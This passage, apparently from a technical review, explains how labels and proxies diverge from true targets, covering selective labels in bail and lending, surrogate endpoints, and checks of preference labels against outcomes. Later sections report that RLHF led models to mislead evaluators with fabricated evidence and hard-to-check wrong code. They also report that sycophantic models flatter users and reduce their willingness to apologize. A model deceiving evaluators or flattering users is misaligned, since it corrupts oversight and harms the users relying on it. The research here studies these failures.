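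Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive the general condition. Let f be the best prediction of the label Y from the existing inputs X, and let g be the best prediction when the model also has an extra input W. Adding W changes the average squared error on the target Y* by

$$E\big[(g-Y^*)^2\big] - E\big[(f-Y^*)^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid X)\big] - 2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(g, Y^* \mid X)\big]$$

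The first term on the right, which is never negative, measures how much the predictions vary because of W among cases with the same X. The second term depends on whether those changes follow the target. If the predictions rise where the target falls, the whole expression is positive and the extra input does harm. It also does harm if the predictions move in the right direction but much too far.

If the label equals the target plus independent random error, the covariance equals the variance. The expression is then negative whenever W changes the predictions, and the usual advice to include more information is correct. Including more information becomes risky when the label differs systematically from the target. If a single input enters the prediction linearly, developers should leave it out when, among cases with the same X, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the target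 in the other, or does not correlate with the target at all.

Analysts can calculate the first of these correlations from their data, but not the second, because it involves the unobserved target. In a dataset of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one American county, the researchers had to simulate true offending under a range of assumptions. Adding the neighborhood made predictions worse when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record. It improved predictions when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

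Another test of the idea used the synthetic patient records that accompany the hospital study. One model predicted future cost from 150 inputs, and a second used only 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every program size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year, and more Black patients.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) reports a related effect of adding race as an input to a cost model built on the same synthetic records. Before the change, White patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score. Adding race made the two groups' costs roughly match, which an analyst who judged fairness by cost would have recorded as an improvement, but the gap in chronic illnesses grew.

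Analysts can use a reference measurement to decide which inputs to keep, even if it covers too few cases to train a model. Removing inputs is harder with a reward model, because it takes the whole answer as input and a developer can't simply delete the answer's length or tone.

### Why tools that find mislabeled examples miss the gap

Several software tools look for labeling mistakes without a reference measurement, and confident learning is a well-known technique for doing this. It trains a model repeatedly, holding out part of the data each time, so that every example gets predicted probabilities from a model that wasn't trained on it. It then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class among examples labeled with it. If an example's predicted probability for a class other than its label exceeds that class's threshold, the tool flags the label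 as a likely mistake.

This works well for accidental errors. If 100 similar cases should all be labeled "yes" and a clerk marks 10 of them "no" by mistake, those 10 stand out. If a flawed rule instead marks 90 of them "no", the tool will tend to flag the 10 correct labels, and if the rule marks all 100 "no", none of the wrong labels will stand out.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an example's true class. A systematic gap between the label and the target breaks that assumption, because errors are more common in particular kinds of case. The signal in the face-image audit described earlier weakened for the same reason. In the hospital data, such a tool may have had no errors to find, since the bills could all have been recorded correctly.

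Automatic cleaning could strengthen a bias in preference labels. If annotators usually choose the longer of two equally useful answers, the labels that conflict with the model's predictions will often be those where someone chose the shorter one. Deleting them as mistakes would leave a dataset that favors length even more.

### When the reference is also imperfect

Few reference measurements are free of error, and what an analyst can conclude depends on the kind of error. Mhasawade and colleagues consider several cases, including a reference that measures the target with random errors that are alike in both groups. If people with equal scores differ by group on this reference, they must also differ on the target. If they do not differ on the reference, they may still differ on the target, because noise can obscure a real gap. In their simulations, the gap looked smaller on the noisier of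 two unbiased references.

The inference is reversed when the reference measurement is a cause of the target, as blood pressure is of strokes. If the groups differ in stroke risk only because of blood pressure, then groups with the same score and equal blood pressure also have equal stroke risk. But unequal blood pressure does not prove unequal stroke risk without further assumptions.

Comparing the label with a biased reference supports neither conclusion. The method that Mhasawade and colleagues describe needs at least one unbiased reference to detect a biased label. They leave open whether analysts can detect one without such a reference.

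Knowing the direction of the bias can still help. Counts of chronic illness come from medical records, which may miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who struggle to get care, as well as care that patients received elsewhere. Yan (2025) describes how such omissions can differ between demographic groups and lead models to underestimate the risk of vulnerable patients. If the hospital's records missed more illness among Black patients, the true gap at equal scores was wider than the recorded 4.8 illnesses against 3.8, so the omissions could not have created the gap.

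When no measurement is trustworthy enough to serve as the standard, analysts sometimes turn to latent class methods. These treat the true answer as an unobserved category and estimate it from the pattern of agreement among several measurements. Take two yes-or-no measurements, A and B. Let π be the share of cases whose true answer is yes. Let Se be a measurement's sensitivity, the share of true yes cases that it marks yes, and Sp its specificity, the share of true no cases that it marks no. If the errors are independent, then

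$$P(\text{both yes}) = \pi\, Se_A\, Se_B + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_A)(1-Sp_B)$$

The other three combinations have similar formulas, and the analyst looks for the values that best reproduce the observed frequencies. Independence here means that, among cases with the same true answer, an error by A does not make an error by B more or less likely.

Two measurements of one population do not give enough information, because the four frequencies must add up to 100% and so provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns. The Hui–Walter method, proposed in 1980, applies both measurements to two populations in which the true answer is yes at different rates. This gives six numbers for six unknowns, provided that each measurement has the same error rates in both populations. Taking a third measurement of a single population also works, because it gives seven numbers for seven unknowns.

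The requirement of equal error rates rules out, for example, treating Black and White patients as the two populations and using high cost as one measurement of high need. Cost misses need more often among Black patients, so the method would assume that the fault the audit is meant to detect does not exist.

Shared errors are a more general problem. Suppose two measurements are each wrong on 20% of cases, whatever the true answer. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of cases and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on 100% and are still wrong on 20%. An analyst who knows that the two are equally accurate, and assumes independent errors, can work backward from the agreement rate to an error rate e by solving

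$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = \text{agreement rate}$$

and taking the answer below 50%.

| Cases on which both are wrong | Agreement rate | Estimated error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 20% | 20% |
| 12% | 84% | 9% | 20% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 0% | 20% |

When measurements share errors, they agree more often and the estimate gets worse, because the formula treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. With the minimum number of measurements or populations, the estimate uses all the available information, leaving none to test whether the errors are independent. A fourth measurement of a single population provides 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which can reveal errors that some of the measurements share, but an error common to all four would still look like the truth.

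Preference labels are especially likely to share errors with the second measurement used to check them. A second group of annotators who follow the same instructions under the same time pressure will probably miss many of the same factual mistakes. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the better answer, may favor longer answers as the annotators do if it learned from similar choices. A better second measurement would have different sources of error from the label. For example, an analyst can run the code in both answers to a programming question, or check each claim in the answers to a factual question against a source the annotators did not consult.

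## Recovering outcomes that past decisions hid

When labels are selective, analysts often lack the best reference measurement for many of the cases they most need to check. Courts never learn whether the defendants they jailed would have returned for trial, and lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each possible decision about the same case. Let D be 1 if a judge releases a defendant and 0 if the judge jails them. Let Y(1) be the outcome after release, with 1 for failing to return to court and 0 for returning, and let Y(0) be the outcome in jail. Court records contain only

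$$Y = D\,Y(1) + (1-D)\,Y(0)$$

Someone in jail can't miss a court date, so Y(0) is always 0. Judges want to predict Y(1), which the records show only for people they released. The failure rate if judges released everyone would be

$$E[Y(1)] = P(D=1)\,E[Y(1)\mid D=1] + P(D=0)\,E[Y(1)\mid D=0]$$

Suppose judges release 70% of defendants, and 15% of those released fail to return to court. These failures make up 10.5% of all defendants. If the jailed 30% had also been released, anywhere from 0% to 100% of them might have failed to return, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 10.5% to 40.5%. Narrowing that range requires more data or an assumption.

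Dropping the cases without outcomes can make a model much worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which training only on accepted cases pushes a model's single parameter to the limit of its range, however far that is from the right value.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) with a method called contraction. It requires decision-makers who handle similar cases but differ in leniency. A lenient judge releases many people whom a strict judge would jail, so the lenient judge's records contain outcomes missing from the strict judge's.

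Suppose a court assigns 1,000 cases at random to each of two judges. One frees 90% of defendants and the other frees 60%. An analyst can test a risk model at the strict judge's release rate as follows:

1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. All of them have recorded outcomes.
2. Sort them by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until 60% of the lenient judge's whole caseload remains free. That rate leaves 400 people in jail, and the judge has already jailed 100, so the analyst removes 300.
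4. Count the failures among the remaining 600 and divide by 1,000.
5. Compare the result with the strict judge's failures, also divided by 1,000.

With invented outcomes, the comparison might look like this:

| Who decides | Released | Failures | Failures as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 | 18% |
| Lenient judge, then the model | 600 | 70 | 7% |
| Strict judge | 600 | 100 | 10% |

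The analyst never has to guess an outcome, because the model only jails more people and never releases anyone who was jailed. The margin of error on the three-point difference is about 2.4 points, so even with 1,000 cases per judge, the analyst can detect only a fairly large advantage.

Contraction can't test a release rate above 90% in this example, because no judge was more lenient than that. The 7% also depends on both the lenient judge, who chose the first 100 people to jail, and the model, which chose the other 300. If that judge was unusually good at noticing danger signs that aren't in the file, the model gets credit for the judge's skill. Contraction also relies on recorded outcomes, so it can't correct a faulty label such as re-arrest.

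*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The courts did not assign judges by lottery, but judges working in the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week had caseloads with similar recorded characteristics.

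The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed another 6.6% of defendants and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear in court. Starting from the people whom the most lenient judges released, the model could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only another 2.8%, or a 20.1% reduction by jailing another 6.6%.

To check whether the lenient judges' skill explained this result, the researchers trained a model only on people those judges had released and used it to predict outcomes for people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been better at using unrecorded information, the people they released would have been safer than their records suggested, and the model would have underestimated the risk for the others. The predictions closely matched the actual outcomes.

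Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated using models trained on different labels to choose whom to release, keeping the number of releases the same as under the judges. A model trained on failure to appear reduced failures to appear by 24.7% and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. A model trained on those re-arrests reduced them by 57.3%. Failure to appear is therefore a weak proxy if the target is serious violence, even though a model can predict it well. Some people released in these simulations had been jailed by the judges, so the results, unlike those from contraction, depend on estimates of missing outcomes.

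### Randomization, natural experiments and adjustment

Analysts can obtain or estimate missing outcomes in three main ways, listed here from the weakest assumptions to the strongest.

| Method | What it assumes | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize a small share of decisions | Staff carry out the random choices | Staff override many choices, or the randomized cases differ from the rest on recorded factors |
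| Use a natural experiment, such as the assignment of judges | Assignment is unrelated to the cases and affects outcomes only through the decision | Caseloads differ on recorded factors, or assignment affects outcomes even where every judge decides alike |
| Adjust for recorded factors | The records include everything that influenced both decision and outcome, and every kind of case sometimes gets each decision | Some kinds of case have no outcomes, or predictions fail on the extra people a lenient judge releases |

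A lender that rejects 10,000 applicants a year could approve 2% of them at random and observe 200 outcomes it would otherwise miss. If about 20% of those borrowers default, the estimated default rate has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The lender bears the losses from this experiment, whereas releasing people from jail at random puts others at risk. Detaining people at random is also hard to defend, so courts have much less room to experiment than a chatbot developer who randomizes which of two answers a user receives.

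Randomizing advice is easier but provides less information. *Triage Score* (2026) analyzes a trial that randomized whether judges saw a risk-based recommendation about bail. Judges who didn't see it required cash bail against a recommendation for release in 52.7% of cases, compared with 46.1% for judges who did. The trial can show how the advice changed decisions, but not what people given cash bail would have done if judges had released them without it.

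Natural experiments use variation that already exists. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the decision but is unrelated to the unrecorded features of a case. Analysts can estimate average risk by extrapolating to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see failure rates of 12%, 14% and 16% among those they release, a straight line through those rates gives 18% at full release. This estimate assumes that the trend continues past the most lenient real judge.

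In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used judge assignment to estimate average misconduct risk for Black and white defendants in New York City, including people whom judges had jailed. They concluded that discrimination accounted for about two thirds of the racial gap in release rates. Comparing only released defendants could not have separated discrimination from differences in risk.

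Adjusting for recorded factors is the easiest method and often the least reliable. The analyst assigns each jailed defendant the average outcome of released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical gang tattoo that judges can see but that is missing from the data. Suppose 20 of 100 young defendants have the tattoo and 60% of them would fail to return, compared with 10% of the others. If judges jail everyone with the tattoo and release the others, the recorded failure rate for young defendants is 10%, but it would be 20% if judges released all 100.

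*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that such adjustment can be badly biased and adds an unobserved factor to the model, so that analysts can see how much their conclusions depend on that factor. Kleinberg and colleagues tested an extreme case by assuming that everyone whom the most lenient judges had jailed would have failed to return. The model's estimated reduction in failures at the judges' release rate fell to about 14%, which was 58.3% of its original size. The model still did better than the judges because most of its advantage came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, whose outcomes were known.

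Standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail even when the records are complete. One reason is that if judges jail every defendant of a certain kind, no released defendant is similar enough to stand in for them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, explains this problem and proposes filling in missing labels using decisions on which experts consistently agree. That is reasonable if the experts are right, but if they share a mistake, the labels will contain it too.

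*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats expert opinion more cautiously. It concerns predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. The researchers use standard accuracy measures for patients whose outcomes are certain. For the others, they use experts' guesses about what would have happened. They report results for the two groups separately.

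Analysts who can't defend any of these assumptions can report a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for when a judge sees information that isn't in the data. It gives exact answers only when outcomes are missing at random among cases with the same records and each kind of case has a real chance of having its outcome observed.

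### When the decision also changes the label's errors

The methods above recover the outcome that someone would have recorded, which may still be a poor measure of the target. The decision can even change the measurement error. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient left out of an extra-care program who has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. In the program, the same patient would have avoided the heart attack but been wrongly diagnosed with one.

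They found signs of this in the hospital cost example. Among patients outside the program, 37% of those without need had high costs, and 39% of those with need did not. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%. Closer supervision may have raised enrolled patients' bills, but the difference may also have arisen partly because the program chose patients partly by predicted cost.

Their method estimates the probability of the target outcome under a chosen decision t, written η\*ₜ(x) for cases with inputs x. Let ηₜ(x) be the probability that the label says yes under the same decision. If αₜ is the label's false positive rate and βₜ its false negative rate, then

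$$\eta_t(x) = (1-\beta_t)\,\eta^*_t(x) + \alpha_t\,\big(1-\eta^*_t(x)\big)$$

For example, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30%, a true risk of 40% produces a recorded risk of 34%. An analyst who knows both error rates can work backward from 34% to 40%.

The method makes four assumptions:

- The error rates can differ between decisions, but under each decision they are the same for every kind of case, and they add up to less than 100%.
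- The recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision actually taken.
- Nothing missing from the records influenced both the decision and the outcome.
- Every kind of case had some chance of receiving each decision.

The analyst splits the data into three parts. The first part provides estimates of the error rates. The second is used to estimate how likely each kind of case was to receive each decision. On the third, the analyst trains a model using only cases that received decision t, with two corrections. Each case gets the weight

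$$w(x) = \frac{P(D=t)}{P(D=t \mid x)}$$

so that kinds of case that rarely received the decision count for more. A corrected penalty replaces the usual one. If ℓ(f, y) is the normal penalty for predicting f when the answer is y, the corrected penalties for labels of 1 and 0 are

$$\tilde\ell(f,1) = \frac{(1-\alpha_t)\,\ell(f,1)-\beta_t\,\ell(f,0)}{1-\alpha_t-\beta_t}, \qquad \tilde\ell(f,0) = \frac{(1-\beta_t)\,\ell(f,0)-\alpha_t\,\ell(f,1)}{1-\alpha_t-\beta_t}$$

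Averaged over the label's random errors, the corrected penalty equals the penalty the model would have received on the target.

Analysts need outside knowledge to estimate the error rates, and Guerdan and colleagues call this knowledge anchor assumptions. If some patients are known to have no risk, any positive labels among them are false, so the lowest predicted label rate equals the false positive rate, α. If some patients are certain to have the outcome, the highest predicted label rate equals 1 − β, where β is the false negative rate. A known average for the target, perhaps from a careful survey, gives another equation relating α and β. Any two of these three assumptions are enough to calculate both error rates.

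Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 simulated cases, where they knew every potential outcome. They varied the balance of false positives and false negatives across five settings.

| What the model corrects for | Accuracy on the target, across settings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47–56% |
| Measurement error only, using the true target | 60–62% |
| The effect of the decision only | 51–75% |
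| Both, with estimated error rates | 65–69% |
| Both, with known error rates | 73–75% |
| Nothing needed: trained on the true potential outcome | 77% |

Correcting only for the decision worked best when false positives and false negatives were equally common, because such errors don't change which answer is more likely. The correction did much worse when one kind of error was more common than the other.

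They also used data from two randomized trials, an Oregon health insurance lottery and a job-training program, after flipping some of the recorded outcomes. With known error rates, the method estimated average treatment effects about as well as a model that saw the original outcomes. The weights made no clear difference here. With estimated error rates, the results depended heavily on the anchors. Assuming that some people were certain to have the outcome worked badly, because the highest risk in the Oregon data was only about 85%. Even with perfect labels, that assumption would lead to an estimated false negative rate of about 15%. In practice, an analyst couldn't discover the mistake from the data, since the target is unobserved.

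The method can therefore help correct a known gap but is poorly suited to discovering one. Its assumption of equal error rates across cases also fails in the hospital example, where the cost label missed need more often among Black patients. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining their method with corrections that vary by group.

### When the proxy improves and patients do worse

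Some analysts use a proxy to judge whether an intervention works. Medical researchers call such a proxy a surrogate endpoint. It lets them run shorter and smaller trials, for example by measuring blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, showed that improving a proxy can worsen the outcome it stands for. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with sudden death, so doctors hoped that suppressing them would save lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. Researchers stopped it early, after an average of 10 months per patient, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo. The drugs had nevertheless suppressed the extra beats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

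Other proxies have failed in the same way. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists fluoride treatment, which increased bone density but also fractures, and hormone replacement therapy, which improved blood lipids but increased heart attacks and deaths.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe its central condition, that the surrogate must capture all of the target's dependence on treatment. With D for the treatment, Y for the proxy and Y\* for the target, this means

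$$P(Y^* \mid Y, D) = P(Y^* \mid Y)$$

The treatment must affect both the proxy and the target, and the proxy must predict the target. Once an analyst knows a patient's proxy value, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the target.

Invented numbers show why the last requirement is not enough by itself:

| Patients | Share with frequent extra beats | Deaths among those with frequent beats | Deaths among those with few | All deaths |
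|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 80% | 6% | 2% | 5.2% |
| Treated | 20% | 15% | 10% | 11% |

Patients with fewer extra beats die less often in both the treated and untreated groups, and the drug greatly reduces extra beats. Deaths still more than double because the drug also kills people in another way. Checking the Prentice condition reveals the problem, because among patients with few extra beats, 10% of treated patients die compared with only 2% of untreated ones.

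Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. A better proxy value must go with a better target value under each treatment, the treatment must improve the proxy across its whole range, and patients with the same proxy value must do at least as well with the treatment as without it. The invented drug meets every condition except the last.

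Even a drug without harmful side effects can improve a proxy without improving the outcome. If damaged heart muscle causes both the extra beats and the deaths, the two will be correlated, but suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that unmeasured common causes can produce the surrogate paradox even in a randomized trial, because the trial randomizes the treatment but not the proxy. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* adds that doctors may change a patient's treatment after seeing the proxy, which also changes how the proxy relates to the final outcome.

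Causes shared by the proxy and the target also weaken the Prentice test. It compares treated and untreated patients who ended up with the same proxy value but who may differ in other ways. Someone who has few extra heartbeats only because of a drug may have a more damaged heart than someone who has few without it. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a proxy can also pass the test for one treatment and fail it for another. Researchers can run the test only where they have measured the target, so it can't justify a proxy that nobody has compared with final outcomes.

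With enough past trials, researchers can check whether treatments that improved the proxy more also improved the target more. Weir and Taylor distinguish this trial-level relationship from the correlation among individual patients. They quote British guidance that patient-level association alone is not enough. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, proposed surrogates usually perform acceptably among patients but less often across trials.

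Training a language model against a reward model is also an intervention judged by a proxy. Reward scores may correlate with usefulness among the answers annotators compared, yet training may raise the scores mainly by making answers longer. To look for the trial-level relationship, a developer can train several policies in different ways, measure how useful each policy's answers are separately from its reward, and check whether the policies that gained the most reward also became the most useful.

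## Checking what people preferred against what happened afterwards

A preference label records what someone thought of an answer soon after reading it. Analysts can test that judgment by finding out whether the answer was correct or whether it helped. Outcome data don't depend on the impression the answer made, so they can expose mistakes that a second group of annotators would repeat.

The most informative design assigns users at random to two versions of a model. Each user rates the answers right away, and the analyst later measures an outcome, such as an exam score. Write S for the rating, T for the outcome (with higher values better) and V for the version, 0 or 1. The analyst estimates two effects:

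$$\Delta_S = E[S \mid V=1] - E[S \mid V=0], \qquad \Delta_T = E[T \mid V=1] - E[T \mid V=0]$$

When Δ_S, the difference in ratings between two versions, and Δ_T, the difference in their outcomes, are both positive, the version that helps more has the higher ratings. If Δ_S is positive but Δ_T is negative, the higher-rated version helps less. One pair of versions gives only one comparison, so showing that ratings generally track outcomes takes many versions, just as validating a surrogate endpoint takes many trials.

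To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, the analyst needs about 16/d² users per version. That is 64 users for half a standard deviation and 1,600 for a tenth. Developers can easily collect that many ratings, but they often can't collect that many outcomes.

### False approvals after training on human feedback

For questions with known answers, analysts can check correctness immediately. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two such tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average.

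The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge the models' answers to 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes and could consult the passage. Programmers had 10 minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew which model had produced an answer.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong answers approved |
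|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues give the increases in the last column as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved wrong answers about 60% more often in both tasks.

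The programmers spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF, so they weren't putting in less effort. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read. In the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence. Models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible rather than reinforcement learning in general.

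Later work disputes how far the result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, leaving 86–88% of the questions without enough text to answer them. The reward models never saw the passage. A policy trained this way can learn to sound right but can hardly learn to answer correctly. Training also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

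Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model, this time supplying full passages and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. They did not rerun the other two cases or repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that truncating passages is common. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

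The human measurements still stand after the critique. The evaluators could consult the passage, and they approved more wrong answers from the trained models. But the critique weakens the inference that normal RLHF produces such models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that approval can diverge from correctness, but poor evidence of how often it does. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

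### Flattering advice

Personal advice has no correct answers to check it against, so researchers have to measure how it affects people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users too much. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

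They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, who were randomly assigned flattering or critical replies. In two, participants imagined being someone in a dilemma whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read one reply. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also became more convinced that they were right and 10–28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. If annotators share these preferences, a reward model trained on their choices will favor flattery. This problem became public in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

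One experiment also varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. They rated the same text higher when they believed a person had written it, but the text's effect on their judgment of the conflict did not differ significantly. Ratings can therefore depend on something that has no detectable effect on the outcome.

These experiments mostly measured intentions that participants stated right after reading, and the researchers did not track whether anyone later apologized. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants often took neutral wording as approval. The imagined dilemmas give clearer evidence of harm than the live chats, because a crowd had already judged who was at fault in the dilemmas. No crowd had judged the conflicts in the live chats, and some of those participants may have had good reason not to apologize.

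### Felt speed and recorded time

People can also misjudge an outcome they have experienced themselves. In a trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced software developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

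The developers reported their own times, so the trial compared two kinds of self-report. The minutes they logged for each task didn't match the overall impression they formed at the end. An analyst who can't observe users directly may therefore still learn something by asking about specific events instead of general satisfaction.

Becker and colleagues measured how long developers took to complete tasks that they had defined before random assignment. Earlier experiments counted lines of code or completed tasks, but these counts can rise without a gain in productivity if AI writes wordier code or developers divide their work into smaller pieces.

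The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its own estimate, which it called "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect on productivity. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers' enthusiasm for AI therefore affected which outcomes METR could observe, a form of the selective labels problem.

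Even a correct measurement of speed might miss the target. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much the value of their work increased ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People may use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project barely needs. These are all self-reports, so they show that respondents see a difference between speed and value, but they don't establish how much either increased.

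### Satisfaction and learning

Exams measure learning independently of students' opinions. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* describes an experiment in high school mathematics. Students with access to ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly but scored 17% worse on a later test than students who practiced without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and left test scores unchanged. Students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education*.

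Other tools have improved learning without making students more satisfied. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and classes were randomly assigned to receive them immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95% CI 0.06 to 0.59). Course evaluations changed by −0.11 standard deviations (95% CI −0.31 to 0.10), so a university relying on them would have seen no reason to adopt the tools.

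A survey that asked students about the tools gave much more favorable results. Among those who had used them, 16 times as many said the tools improved the educational experience as said they worsened it. The survey had no control group, and only 2,019 of 4,898 students replied. It also asked about the tools, while course evaluations covered the whole course or its instructor. The favorable opinions fit the exam results in the university trial but not in the high school experiment, so an analyst with only the opinions couldn't have told the two cases apart.

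*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the many-version test the question requires. The researchers randomly assigned students to different AI tutors, a human tutor or no tutoring, and measured gains on practice versions of the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. One hour with an AI tutor raised scores by about six percentage points more than an hour of unrelated videos. Separately, 51 expert human tutors made 2,028 pairwise reviews of lesson plans and practice problems written by the AI tutors, and the researchers converted these preferences into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

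The researchers have released data on expert preferences and student gains for many of the same AI tutors. In the mathematics section, students disputed fewer answers from tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred, with a rank correlation of 0.71. This is some evidence for the experts' judgment, although a disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong. The tutors that experts prefer may still not be the ones that help students learn most. Experts especially favored Anthropic's models, but Google's Gemini models produced four of the five largest average gains among the strongest mathematics students.

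Even this design leaves much uncertainty about whether preferences predict learning. If an analyst found a correlation of 0.5 between preference scores and learning gains across 12 tutors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8. Adding students would make the estimate of each tutor's gain more precise, but narrowing the interval much would require more tutors.

### Judging an answer after seeing its consequences

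In hindsight feedback, people rate an answer after they learn what followed from it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an immediate rating is partly a prediction of the outcome, and that the answer itself can distort this prediction. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely says that a model has it. The shopper buys the television and gives the chatbot a high rating, then discovers at home that the television doesn't have 8K.

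In simplified form, let s be the state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and let z be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. U(s,z) is how well things turn out if the shopper acts on z. The two kinds of rating then estimate

$$V_{\text{now}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = E_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

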